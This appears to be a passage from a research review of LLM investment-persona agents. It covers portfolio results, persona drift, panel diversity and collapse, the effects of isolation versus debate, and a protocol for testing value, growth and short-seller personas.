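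The portfolios did differ. The Buffett agent repeatedly chose a few large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Piotroski agent replaced many holdings each quarter, and the Greenblatt agent fell in between. The rules alone explain much of this, without any judgement by GPT-4o. Piotroski's score depends on whether a company's figures have improved since the previous year, which changes often, while high profitability tends to last longer.

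GPT-4o's own contribution is hard to isolate. It had to scale and add up the scores for about 100 companies without writing out the calculations, then give a one-sentence reason for each company. *GuruAgents* reports no repeat runs and no agent with a neutral prompt, so arithmetic errors could explain some of the holdings.

The Buffett agent's concentrated portfolio suggests that GPT-4o departed from its rules. The prompt tells the agent to include every eligible company in proportion to its score, which can't exceed 1. With 100 companies and an average score of 0.5, even a company with a perfect score would get only 2% of the portfolio. That rule could produce a concentrated portfolio only if missing data excluded most of the companies. GPT-4o may have favoured famous companies without being told to, as other models did in the tests of product bias. A developer could check by calculating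 the scores in ordinary code and comparing the resulting portfolio with GPT-4o's.

The returns received the most attention, but the published figures conflict:

| Portfolio | Reported annual growth | Average daily return, as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buffett agent | 42.2% | 26.0% |
| Piotroski agent | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| Graham agent | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| Altman agent | 25.7% | 17.4% |
| Greenblatt agent | 19.4% | 13.4% |
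| Nasdaq-100 | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| S&P 500 | 26.3% | 25.0% |

An average of 26.0% a year can compound to at most about 30%, not 42.2%. The two columns are consistent for the indexes but not for any of the agents, so the agents' figures probably use different periods or ways of counting days. In the right-hand column, no agent beat the Nasdaq-100.

Even if the 42.2% figure is correct, it covers less than two years, a period when large technology companies did very well. The agents made only about seven rounds of decisions, and with five agents, one was likely to do well by luck. A portfolio of Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA would have earned the same return whether it came from Buffett's principles, a formula or the model's bias toward famous companies.

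The Buffett agent's NVIDIA purchases also contrast with FundaPod's Buffett memo, which concluded "Don't Buy". The dates, prices and rules were all different. The *GuruAgents* prompt rewards current profitability, while FundaPod's pack required a ten-year earnings estimate that, according to the model's output, it could not make. The two developers based their methods on the same investor's writings, but those methods could easily lead to different decisions about the same company.

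### Keeping to an instruction for months

THEATRON tests a persona's consistency across runs more than its persistence over time. Every day, the model received the persona's description again, along with that day's evidence, the result of its last decision and its total return so far. It did not accumulate old notes that could distract it. The between/within ratio also averages over all the days, so it can't show whether a persona was weaker in May than in January.

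In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas weaken over time. They gave 18 models one of three instructions about risk, from preserving capital to pursuing aggressive growth, and had them trade in simulated markets. One version of each agent received its instruction only in the system prompt, while another also received a reminder with every new set of market data.

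In a simulated crash, the gap between the two versions was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the run as in the first. Unrelated text of the same length did not have the same effect as the reminder, so the content of the instruction seems to matter. In a flat market with little to trade on, reminders kept cautious agents closer to their instructions but made aggressive agents worse.

Safder and colleagues attribute the growing gap to market information that accumulates and weakens the instruction. This is doubtful because they also describe the ordinary agent as stateless, so each decision depends only on the persona and the current market data. The gap could instead have grown because small differences in trading added up in the agents' portfolios.

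Other evidence suggests that drift depends on the model and the task. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price by a certain date. The agents chose set prices that suited their instructions, slightly below the market price when protecting a portfolio and slightly above it when seeking profit. The length of their contracts depended on the model. Only one model, under one instruction, kept drifting from its intended exposure to the market.

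Developers can monitor drift automatically, but a single score may hide it. *CLQT* (2026) averages four measures: stability of style, consistency in how much the agent trades, adherence to its own signals, and adherence to its instructions. An average below 0.7 triggers a warning and limits the size of trades. An agent that scores 1 on the first three measures and 0 on adherence to its instructions averages 0.75, so it gets no warning.

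Another approach is to give the persona no history. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents named after famous traders receive the same daily briefing and never see their past results. Another part of the system keeps those records for a manager agent, which reads them before it decides on a trade. A run of losses therefore can't push a trend follower towards another style. The drawback is that such an agent can't act on conditions it set earlier, such as the short seller's promise to close its position in Ostrey if customers paid.

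An agent's memory can also preserve outdated instructions. Barton and colleagues found an agent that made 31 of its 32 trades under a strategy its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

Their records from real use also show that agents' trades depended on other parts of the software as well as the written strategy. On one platform, settings for risk and trading frequency overrode what users had written, but on its successor the written strategy often overrode the frequency setting. The successor also showed agents a short list of the assets that had moved or traded the most. Agents made 46.5% of their new trades in assets on that list, when random choice would have led to 8.9%, and they favoured those assets under every type of strategy.

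## Whether a panel of personas is more varied than one model

Even if a value persona and a short-seller persona each decide consistently, adding more personas may not give an investor more opinions, because personas with different names and methods can still make the same mistakes. Several researchers have built panels of dozens to thousands of personas and measured how much their answers differ.

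### Why shared errors limit a panel

Suppose that *n* analysts value Ostrey Pumps, the invented company, and that a developer averages their valuations. Each valuation has a typical error (standard deviation) of *σ*. The errors of any two analysts have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The average then has an error with

*variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)*

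The typical error of the average is the square root of this. The table shows it for analysts who are each typically wrong by $200 million.

| Correlation between errors | 5 analysts | 25 analysts | 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $89 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| 0.5 | $155 million | $144 million | $142 million |
| 0.9 | $192 million | $190 million | $190 million |

Five analysts cut the typical error by more than half if their errors are unrelated, but even a hundred are hardly better than one if the correlation between their errors is 0.9. Adding analysts shrinks only the second part of the formula, so the typical error can never fall below *σ* times the square root of *ρ*.

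In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) use the same assumption of equally correlated errors to study how the average forecast improves as a panel of economists grows. They call such averages "portfolios" of forecasts. Adding a forecaster who makes the same mistakes as the others does little to improve the average, much as adding another oil company does little to diversify a portfolio of oil companies.

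Disagreement within a panel is useful only when it comes from information or reasoning that some members have and others lack. A developer could add random noise to one model's valuation a hundred times and get a hundred different answers, but their average would be close to the original valuation and would repeat its error.

The formula applies to averages, and votes behave similarly. But an investor who reads each memo separately can benefit from a panel even if most of its members agree. If four personas overlook Ostrey's unpaid bills and one asks about them, a vote discards the warning, but a careful reader may act on it.

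### One hundred investors on GPT-4o

Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* describes an experiment in which Steven Edwards wrote 100 investor personas for GPT-4o, with philosophies that included value, growth, momentum and contrarian investing. Each persona named 50 US-listed stocks, and the 50 stocks with the most mentions became a consensus portfolio. Edwards also asked GPT-4o once for a portfolio using a neutral prompt.

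The neutral portfolio shared 46 of its 50 stocks (92%) with the consensus portfolio, whose stocks were all in the S&P 500. When Edwards drew random groups of 25 personas, their votes already reproduced about 88% of the full panel's portfolio. He concluded that the personas' choices mostly reflect how prominent companies are in the media, and that the panel lacks the independence a wise crowd needs.

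Using 99 more personas changed only four stocks, so the panel adds little for someone who wants to buy the consensus. This result is weaker evidence that the personas agreed with each other, because together they named 1,059 different stocks, of which 1,009 did not reach the consensus. If every persona named 50 stocks, at least 1,009 of the 5,000 choices fell outside the consensus, an average of at least ten per persona.

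A vote for the top 50 hides the choices that differ between personas. Suppose every persona names the same 30 famous companies and 20 that suit its own philosophy. The famous companies win the vote, and most of the others drop out. A hundred human fund managers might also produce a consensus full of very large companies, because so many portfolios hold them.

The result for 25 personas has a similar problem. The 88% figure shows that the vote was stable, but a vote can be stable even when the personas disagree, just as a good opinion poll of 1,000 divided voters gives nearly the same result as one of 10,000. It would be more informative to compare the average overlap between two personas' lists with the overlap between two runs of the neutral prompt. Without the second figure, chance can't be ruled out as the reason for some of the 1,059 stocks, especially since Edwards deliberately set how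 random the personas' answers would be.

The personas also chose stocks from memory, with no prices, accounts or news, so the model had little to use except which companies it associated with each philosophy. This is a reasonable test of asking a chatbot for stock tips, but much weaker evidence about a panel that reads company filings.

The consensus portfolio, weighted by company size, returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days from January 2024, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 15.3%. After adjusting for six common sources of return, Edwards still found an unexplained gain of about 10% a year, which he thinks most likely came from the portfolio's concentration in large technology companies during an AI boom. In their study of short-, medium- and long-term personas, Abe and colleagues also reported that trading on a combination of personas beat holding the portfolio. But that combination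 predicted no better than repeated runs of one persona, so neither return is evidence of varied opinions.

### Thousands of simulated economists

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave a much larger panel the same data and measured its disagreement directly. They had GPT-4o imitate the economists who answer the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, using 2,368 personas in each of 50 quarterly rounds between 2013 and 2025. The model forecast inflation, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), growth and unemployment. In each round they also ran the same prompt 100 times without a persona.

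The personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. The average errors with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.31). The personas' forecasts also varied far less than the human panel's. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecasts within a typical round, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Personas | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|
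| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| Growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.194 |

For current-year inflation, the middle half of the personas typically gave exactly the same number.

Despite this agreement, the personas' median forecast was about as accurate as the human median. Up to 2023, the personas' median forecast of current-year inflation was wrong by an average of 0.20 points, and the human median by 0.19. If each forecaster's squared error is roughly the square of the panel's error plus the square of that forecaster's distance from the panel, the members shared about 98% of the error among the personas (0.20² out of 0.20² + 0.030²) and nearer 60% among the people. Some shared error is unavoidable, since no economist can foresee every oil shock. But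 a reader who used the personas' spread to judge uncertainty would have been far too confident, because the panel's error was more than six times that spread.

The choice of personas is one of two design features that probably reduced the disagreement. Iadisernia and Camassa used another model to filter a public collection of about 370 million descriptions, keeping only those that were neutral, concerned with the euro area and knowledgeable about monetary policy. The filter rejected any persona described as "skeptical of", "a critic of" or "optimistic about" something. One rejected persona saw central banks as a major impediment to growth. It would have been a poor imitation of a central bank's usual forecaster, but it was more likely than most to disagree with the others.

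The prompt also contained the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round. The January 2013 prompt, for example, listed the last panel's inflation forecasts of 1.9% for 2015 and 2.0% for 2017. The model had to return its own numbers with no explanation, so it could repeat the old forecasts or adjust them slightly, whatever its persona. The tiny spread for long-term inflation fits this explanation, since new data gives little reason to change a five-year forecast. Human forecasters can also read the previous survey, but they have their own models and sources.

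Every version of the prompt included the old forecasts, so the experiment can't show how much of the agreement came from them. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest removing these forecasts in future work. They compared the spread of the personas only with that of people. Comparing it with the spread of the 100 runs without a persona would show whether the personas produced any disagreement beyond chance.

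An earlier study, *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about accuracy. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to imitate the American version of the survey, with forecasts covering 1999 to 2023. They built each persona from public information about a real participant, including name, education, employer and country of origin. They removed information from the prompt in steps and compared the errors with those of the full version, which are set to 1.00 in the table.

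| Information in the prompt | Error, current quarter | Error, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, latest data and past panel forecasts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latest data and past panel forecasts | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Past panel forecasts only | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| None of these | 8.88 | 2.52 |

Removing the personas raised the average error by 14% for the current quarter and 6% for a year ahead, but only 5 of the 44 comparisons were statistically significant, and forecasts of several variables improved without a persona. In later slides, Hansen and colleagues describe the loss from removing personal characteristics as slight. The two studies' findings are therefore closer than their headlines suggest. Any benefit from the personas is small in both, and in the American study it is tiny compared with the benefit of the data and past forecasts.

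The small benefit may come from what the model had learned about the forecasters rather than from a different way of thinking. The prompt gave the real forecaster's name, and the model's training data covered almost the whole period, so the model could have associated some names with published forecasts or with the views of their employers.

The studies also differ on how much the personas disagree. Hansen and colleagues report that their simulated panel reproduces the spread of the human panel's forecasts. But the February 2025 draft seems to pool all the forecasts from 1999 to 2023. If so, the spread includes changes in the economy over 25 years, which would hide a lack of disagreement within each quarter. The round-by-round figures from the European study are a better guide to how much disagreement a user would see on one day.

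### How much human investors disagree

Human investors with different styles disagree, but so do investors with the same style. In their 2016 draft, Cookson and Niessner used a sample of about 1.4 million messages about 100 companies, posted on the social network StockTwits by 11,876 users with five different investment approaches. Users had labelled some of the messages as bullish or bearish, and a program classified the rest from their text.

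One study compared users' opinions of the same company on the same day. Differences between investment approaches accounted for 47.7% of the disagreement, and differences among users with the same approach accounted for the rest. The study attributes the first share to interpretation and the second to information, which makes the split roughly even.

If this carries over to personas, a panel with one value investor, one growth investor and one momentum investor would lack about half of the disagreement found among people, even if each persona imitated its style perfectly. Two copies of a value persona that receive the same file don't have the differences in information that two human value investors may have from talking to different customers or reading different trade magazines.

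The human styles also differed in more than their general optimism. Differences between companies and dates explained 10.7% of the variation in average opinion, and adding each style's usual level of optimism explained only about one percentage point more. The styles must therefore have disagreed about particular companies on particular days, which is closer to reordering than to a level shift. Some of this disagreement was probably chance, because the median was ten messages per company per day, and dividing ten messages among five styles would produce differences even if the labels were random.

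Disagreement among investors who share an approach was associated with 2.5 to 4 times as much trading volume as disagreement between approaches, according to the CFA Institute's summary of Cookson and Niessner's work. In a follow-up, *Investor Disagreement*, Cookson and Niessner (2023) found that the general link between disagreement and trading volume held through 2021. A simulated market with only one persona per approach could therefore miss much of what makes people trade.

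### Persona collapse

Persona collapse happens when many different personas give nearly the same answers. The most detailed study of it is *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combined 26 characteristics, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, into 1,144 personas and ran them on eight models. Every persona rated 44 statements in a personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced itself. The study compared the personality test results with those of 2,058 real people.

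They used three measures because each can miss something:

- **Coverage** is the share of real people whose answers have a persona's answers close by. It is low if the personas resemble only a few kinds of people.
- **Clustering** is about 0.5 when answers are scattered irregularly and approaches 1 when they form tight groups.
- **Complexity** estimates how many independent ways the answers vary in. It is low if, for example, knowing how sociable a persona is allows one to predict all its other answers.

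| Personality test | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her gave very varied answers, but hardly any resembled a real person's. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained for role-play, gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to improve coverage or complexity and made clustering worse.

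The models that followed their assigned personality traits most closely also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between personas with high and low levels of a trait, divided by the spread within each group. The gap was more than 6 in every model that followed the traits very closely, compared with about 0.1 to 0.5 for ordinary differences between groups of people. That comparison is harsh, because people selected for being very sociable or very shy would also differ far more than ordinary groups. Giving each trait only three possible levels also encourages clusters. Still, an investment panel could have the same problem. Value personas that reject every expensive company are easy to tell from growth personas, but ten of them are no more useful than one.

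Results on one task did not predict results on another. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most clustered model on the personality test, used the widest range of answers on the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality test, yet all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer to 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. A developer therefore can't rely on a personality test to choose a model for an investment panel. Varied answers may also have little to do with the personas' views, since in every model the assigned political ideology explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements.

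In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that describing personas in more detail, which a developer might do to prevent collapse, can make them more alike. They started with age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. At each stage, they averaged the model's internal activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions and measured the distance between personas. On a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to less than 6 for the most detailed ones.

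A smaller distance inside the model doesn't necessarily mean more similar decisions, but the detailed personas also predicted customers' behaviour less accurately. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.80% of the time, compared with 52.66% for customer profiles written by a model and 50.74% for profiles written by experts. The extra details were mostly facts about a person, such as education and background. The study doesn't show that investors become more alike when the added details are instructions, such as subtracting the rise in unpaid bills from profit.

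### Where personas do add variety

Personas add more when the question is open-ended. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) gave seven models 100 questions from real users on subjects such as social norms, religion and economic systems. Yao used 20 personas, each in four versions, from one sentence naming an occupation to a biography of about 150 words. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning and how many categories they formed.

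Giving the model a one-sentence occupation increased the variety of opinions in all seven models and provided most of the total gain from personas. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and in three models it reduced the variety. The full biography restored some of the lost variety. Raising the model's randomness or telling it to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, and the occupation increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler methods.

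Personas with full biographies produced an average of 204 opinions per question, compared with 338 with no persona. But when Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, the personas' opinions covered 13% to 61% more categories, so the variety didn't come from longer answers.

Adding personas also increased variety more than lengthening their descriptions did. Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups of five and found that 59% to 82% of the opinion categories in one group had no close match in another. Some of this difference is due to chance, since two random halves of the answers generated without a persona also differed in about 30% of their categories.

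This result looks very different from that of the 2,368 economist personas, which gave almost identical forecasts. The tasks probably explain much of the contrast. The economist personas had to give a number after reading the last panel's predictions, while Yao's personas could choose what to discuss. An investment memo requires both forecasting and choosing what to discuss, so personas may raise different concerns about Ostrey and still estimate nearly the same profit for next year.

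Yao's measure counts different opinions whether or not they are correct or relevant. A teacher and a farmer might make different points about Ostrey yet both miss the unpaid bills.

### Mixing models

A developer can also run the panel on several models. None of these panel studies shows whether using several models adds more variety than using several personas. Edwards used one model, and Yao tested seven but measured variety only within each one.

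Some of the evidence on single agents suggests that the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of persona. In Asaad and colleagues' experiment with identical passages, the risk manager persona's effect varied more across the twelve models than the nine personas' effects varied on DeepSeek-V3.1. This compares extremes, and some of the models were small, so part of the difference may come from misread passages rather than usefully different views.

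Different models also share some leanings. When tested without a persona, for example, they preferred contrarian arguments and Apple shares. A vote among those models would keep these leanings.

An invented example shows why it may be best to vary both the model and the persona. Suppose that one analyst's typical error is $200 million, as before, and that half of the variance in that error is common to all models, 30% comes from the particular model and 20% from the particular persona.

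| Panel of five | Remaining share of the variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Five personas on one model | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 | $183 million |
| One persona on five models | 0.5 + 0.3/5 + 0.2 = 0.76 | $174 million |
| Five personas, each on a different model | 0.5 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/5 = 0.60 | $155 million |

The first two rows would switch order if personas contributed more of the error than models do. If all five models are about equally good, the third panel does best in either case, without extra calls. Adding a much weaker model could easily make the panel worse.

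### Isolation and debate

Personas with different views can lose those differences by reading one another's work. Zhu and colleagues therefore have each FundaPod agent write its memo without exchanging messages with the others or reading the shared record of earlier research. A master agent then compares the memos and points out disagreements and gaps, and a human portfolio manager decides what to believe. Zhu and colleagues compare this to hedge funds such as Millennium and Citadel, where separate teams invest independently under central supervision.

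One argument comes from Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 economic model of "informational cascades". Suppose analysts judge Ostrey one after another, and each has private evidence that is right six times in ten. They can see earlier recommendations but not the evidence behind them. If the first two recommend buying, the third should too, even if their own evidence favors selling, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The third recommendation therefore tells the fourth analyst nothing new, and the fourth faces the same choice. Everyone afterwards recommends buying, and the reader never learns what their private evidence was.

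The loss of accuracy can be large. The first two analysts are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, their recommendations cancel out and the next pair starts again. A long line of analysts therefore settles on the right answer only about 69% of the time (0.36 / 0.52), however many join it. If 101 analysts judged independently and took a majority vote, they would be right about 98% of the time. The 98% figure assumes that their errors are unrelated, which is unlikely for personas on one model.

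The other argument for isolating the agents comes from experiments with language models. Zhu and colleagues cite Smit and colleagues (2024) for evidence that much of the apparent benefit of debate comes from combining several independent answers, and that further rounds can reinforce errors when the agents are similar. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested FundaPod's personas with and without debate, so the case for isolating investment agents relies on results from other tasks.

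Yao tests more directly how discussion affects variety. When personas answered alone, full biographies increased the number of opinion categories by 46%. When five personas discussed a question for three rounds and could read all earlier messages, the increase was 15%. Telling them to disagree or to cover more ground did not spread their opinions further apart than a neutral instruction did, and telling them to agree brought their opinions closer together.

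The best result came from privately asking each persona two neutral follow-up questions, such as what other thoughts it had. With this method, the biographies increased the number of categories by 82%. A developer who wants more from a short-seller persona could try asking it to continue before showing it anyone else's memo.

Discussion still produced opinions that private questioning missed. On average, about 79% of the opinion categories from one method had no close match in the other, compared with about 29% expected by chance. An investment team could therefore collect independent memos first, then let the agents discuss them, and keep the versions from before and after. The agents might catch a factual mistake during discussion, such as a value persona's misreading of a debt repayment date, and the original memos would preserve any objection that an agent later dropped.

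Keeping agents apart also doesn't protect them from errors in what they all read. FundaPod's personas work from the same stored filings and extracted figures. If the extraction program recorded Ostrey's unpaid bills as $59 million instead of $95 million, every persona would see a slight fall in the bills, and the short seller would lose its main argument.

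## How to test a set of investment personas

A developer can't tell from published results whether a particular set of personas works, because the effects depend on the model, the wording and the task. Zhu and colleagues write that investors with different styles "may examine the same company but ask different questions". A developer can check whether this is true of a value, a growth and a short-seller persona by separating each persona's voice from its method and comparing every difference with those that arise by chance.

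### Fix the evidence first

In the main version of the test, every agent reads the same file on each company, with the same passages in the same order and the same share price. Asaad and colleagues checked that the passages they gave to different personas matched byte for byte.

Twenty companies are enough for a first test if they vary. Some should be ones that the personas ought to judge differently, such as a dull, cheap company and an expensive one that is growing fast. Others should be ones that every persona ought to reject, such as a company close to bankruptcy. The developer should write down these expectations before running the test. Recent filings from little-known companies are best, because the model is less likely to have learned an opinion about them in training.

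In a second version, each agent chooses its own evidence from a frozen archive, with the same search tool and a shared limit of, say, eight documents. This version shows whether a persona changes what the agent looks up, but its results are harder to interpret because early choices affect later ones. An agent that opens a competitor's price list will probably ask about competitors next. Ji and colleagues had the same difficulty with their longer conversations. The role was the only difference between prompts at the opening but not afterward, so the researchers treat later differences as features of the whole exchange, not direct effects of the role.

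### Build the voice and the method separately

The developer writes two cards for each style. The voice card describes how the persona writes, and the method card lists the persona's questions, calculations and rules.

| Style | Voice card | Method card |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Folksy first-person sentences with comparisons to farming | Ask whether customers can leave. Estimate what the business is worth, and buy only at a price at least 20% lower. |
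| Growth | Long sentences, technical vocabulary and questions to the reader | Ask whether sales can double in five years and what happens after ten. Accept a high price if the company could become five times as large. |
| Short seller | Clipped sentences, numbered points and no adjectives | Compare profit with cash received. Check which debts fall due soon, and name an event that would expose any problem. |

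Each style then has three personas: one with only the voice card, one with only the method card and one with both. The neutral baseline has neither card. That makes ten conditions. Running each condition five times on each of 20 companies takes 1,000 runs per model.

A voice card shouldn't name Warren Buffett, because the name alone could bring in what the model knows about his method. It also shouldn't include words such as "suspicious" or "optimistic", which describe an attitude to the evidence. In a similar task, *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) rewrote people's messages to chatbots in the voices of invented users. Separate settings for features such as punctuation, abbreviations and message structure matched the intended style more closely than a description of one or two sentences.

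The voices also have to be noticeably different, or the voice-only personas test nothing. *Back in Style* (2026) found that simple persona archetypes produced almost indistinguishable writing styles, while detailed descriptions of how each persona speaks made the styles moderately distinct. The developer should confirm that readers can tell the voice-only memos apart before going further.

Using separate cards for voice and method also tests the common assumption that a persona changes how a model responds but not what it reasons about. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), for example, models personas this way, though it acknowledges that the two are entangled in practice. If the voice-only memos raise different questions from the baseline memos, the voice has changed the content. If the combined and method-only personas give the same results, the voice only makes the memos more entertaining.

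All ten conditions need the same memo headings and length limit. Even so, a method persona may differ from the baseline simply because it has a checklist and the baseline doesn't. Comparing the three method-only personas with one another avoids that problem.

### Add reworded personas and a second model

A persona's effect may depend on the exact wording of its card, as Wang and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B. Checking for this means rewording each of the nine cards once and running each new version twice on every company, which adds 360 runs. Someone other than the writer should confirm that both versions of each card give the same instructions.

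Testing one model takes 2,360 runs, which cover the fixed-evidence version, the version where agents choose their evidence, and the rewordings. Repeating these runs on a model from another company brings the total to 4,720. If the voice-only short seller asks about cash on only one model, the question probably comes from what that model associates with the writing style.

### Rewrite every memo in the same plain prose

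Before comparing what the memos claim, the developer removes their voices:

1. A program replaces every figure in the memo with a placeholder, so that the rewriting model can't alter it.
2. A model that doesn't know which persona wrote the memo rewrites it in short, neutral sentences under fixed headings. It leaves out the verdict and replaces catchphrases, so that "moat" becomes "lasting advantage over competitors".
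3. The program restores the figures and rejects any rewrite that has lost one.
4. Another model lists the memo's claims, one per line.

Doan and colleagues protected numbers and quotations in the same way. Their results also show why the developer needs to check the rewrites. A model judge rated 96.6% of them as keeping the user's intent, but by a stricter check only about three in four messages still made exactly the same request. The others had gained or lost content or changed in scope.

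Even a small omission in rewriting can remove the persona's interpretation, which the test is meant to detect. For example, the value persona wrote that unpaid bills at Ostrey Pumps, the invented company, were up "probably because of large orders late in the year". A rewriter that shortens this to "unpaid bills rose" keeps the fact but drops the persona's explanation. The developer should compare the claims before and after rewriting in a sample of memos from every condition.

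Rewriting can also add a slant. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after language models rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often predicted that the writers were older and had stronger moral concerns. The same model should therefore rewrite all the memos, including the baseline ones, so that any slant affects every condition.

### What to measure

**Questions.** A model lists the questions that each memo answers. The claim that Ostrey's unpaid bills rose much faster than its sales, for instance, answers "Has the profit arrived as cash?" Two questions match if a full answer to one would also answer the other. The matching model doesn't see the personas' names, and a person checks some of its decisions. The overlap between memos A and B is

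*overlap = ½ × (matches / questions in A + matches / questions in B)*

If A answers 8 questions, B answers 12 and 6 of them match, the overlap is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

This number means little by itself. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) used two-way matching to compare the questions that different models wrote when planning how to organise a body of knowledge. Gemini and GPT shared 56.2% of their questions in one subject area, but the models shared almost none in two others. An overlap of 40% between two personas could therefore be high or low, depending on how much two runs of the same persona overlap on the same company.

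The developer should calculate the overlap once with all the questions and once without those printed on the method cards. The first figure partly measures whether the agents follow instructions, and the second covers only the questions they came up with themselves.

**Documents.** In the version where agents choose their evidence, the same formula measures the overlap between the documents they open. For long filings, counting passages is better than counting documents, because two agents can open the same annual report and read different parts of it.

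**Claims.** The formula also works for the claims in the rewritten memos. When two memos share a claim, a rater who doesn't know the personas marks it as decisive or minor in each memo.

The developer counts how often two memos on the same company give different verdicts, and how often each persona's verdict is "buy", "hold" or "sell". The second count shows whether there is action collapse.

**The order of companies.** Each memo also scores the company from −100 to 100, a scale wide enough to prevent many ties. Running a persona five times on all 20 companies gives five rankings. The developer calculates the rank correlation between repeat runs of the same persona and compares it with the correlation between different personas. Small differences mean little with only 20 companies, since two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 0.45 or below −0.45 about one time in twenty.

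Every memo has to name a fact and a price that would reverse its conclusion. The developer then has to test whether they do, because models are poor at predicting their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict simple things, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model what change to the facts would have reversed its prediction, and tried that change in a new conversation.

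In the income task, the suggested changes worked 97% of the time, but they were often far larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the biggest house the rules allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the suggestions in the income task succeeded. These models are old, but the check is easy to repeat on new ones.

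For prices, a program can find where a persona stops recommending a purchase without asking the model. It raises Ostrey's market value from $600 million in steps of $50 million, runs the persona five times at each step and records the first value at which most runs no longer recommend a purchase. If the value persona stops at $700 million and the baseline at $900 million, the method card has probably changed how the model evaluates the price. If both stop at $800 million, it probably hasn't, even if the value memo discusses paying a fair price at length.

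### Why text similarity and AI judges can mislead

Measuring the similarity of the memos' embeddings would be quicker, but embeddings mix wording with content. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a small embedding model on 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite that kept the facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as magnesium replaced with beryllium. In 99.58% of cases, the near-copy's embedding was closer to the original's than the rewrite's was.

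The faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of this result, but the model also rated the altered copies closer to the originals when the rewrites were shorter. Adeola then trained the model to put facts first, and it still rated the altered copy closer about 71% of the time. A larger embedding model might do better. But in an investment test, two folksy memos that disagree about whether Ostrey's bills rose or fell could look more alike than a folksy memo and a formal one that agree on everything.

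Separating content from wording automatically is difficult. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tried to split embeddings into a content part and a style part, and found that the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. *Content vs. Form* (2026) found that the embeddings it used to represent content already contained much of what its style measures explained about essay scores.

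A shared subject also makes texts look alike. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared 319 posts by 30 students and concluded that one embedding model seemed to recognise authors partly because each student tended to post in one course. Memos about Ostrey will resemble one another whichever persona writes them, so the developer should compare only memos on the same company.

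A language model that judges which memo is better may reward its presentation. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with features such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one:

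| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, and formatting is only one part of a voice, but other research has found a similar bias in models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes work by Wu and Aji in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the writing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that rich formatting and fake references sway human judges too.

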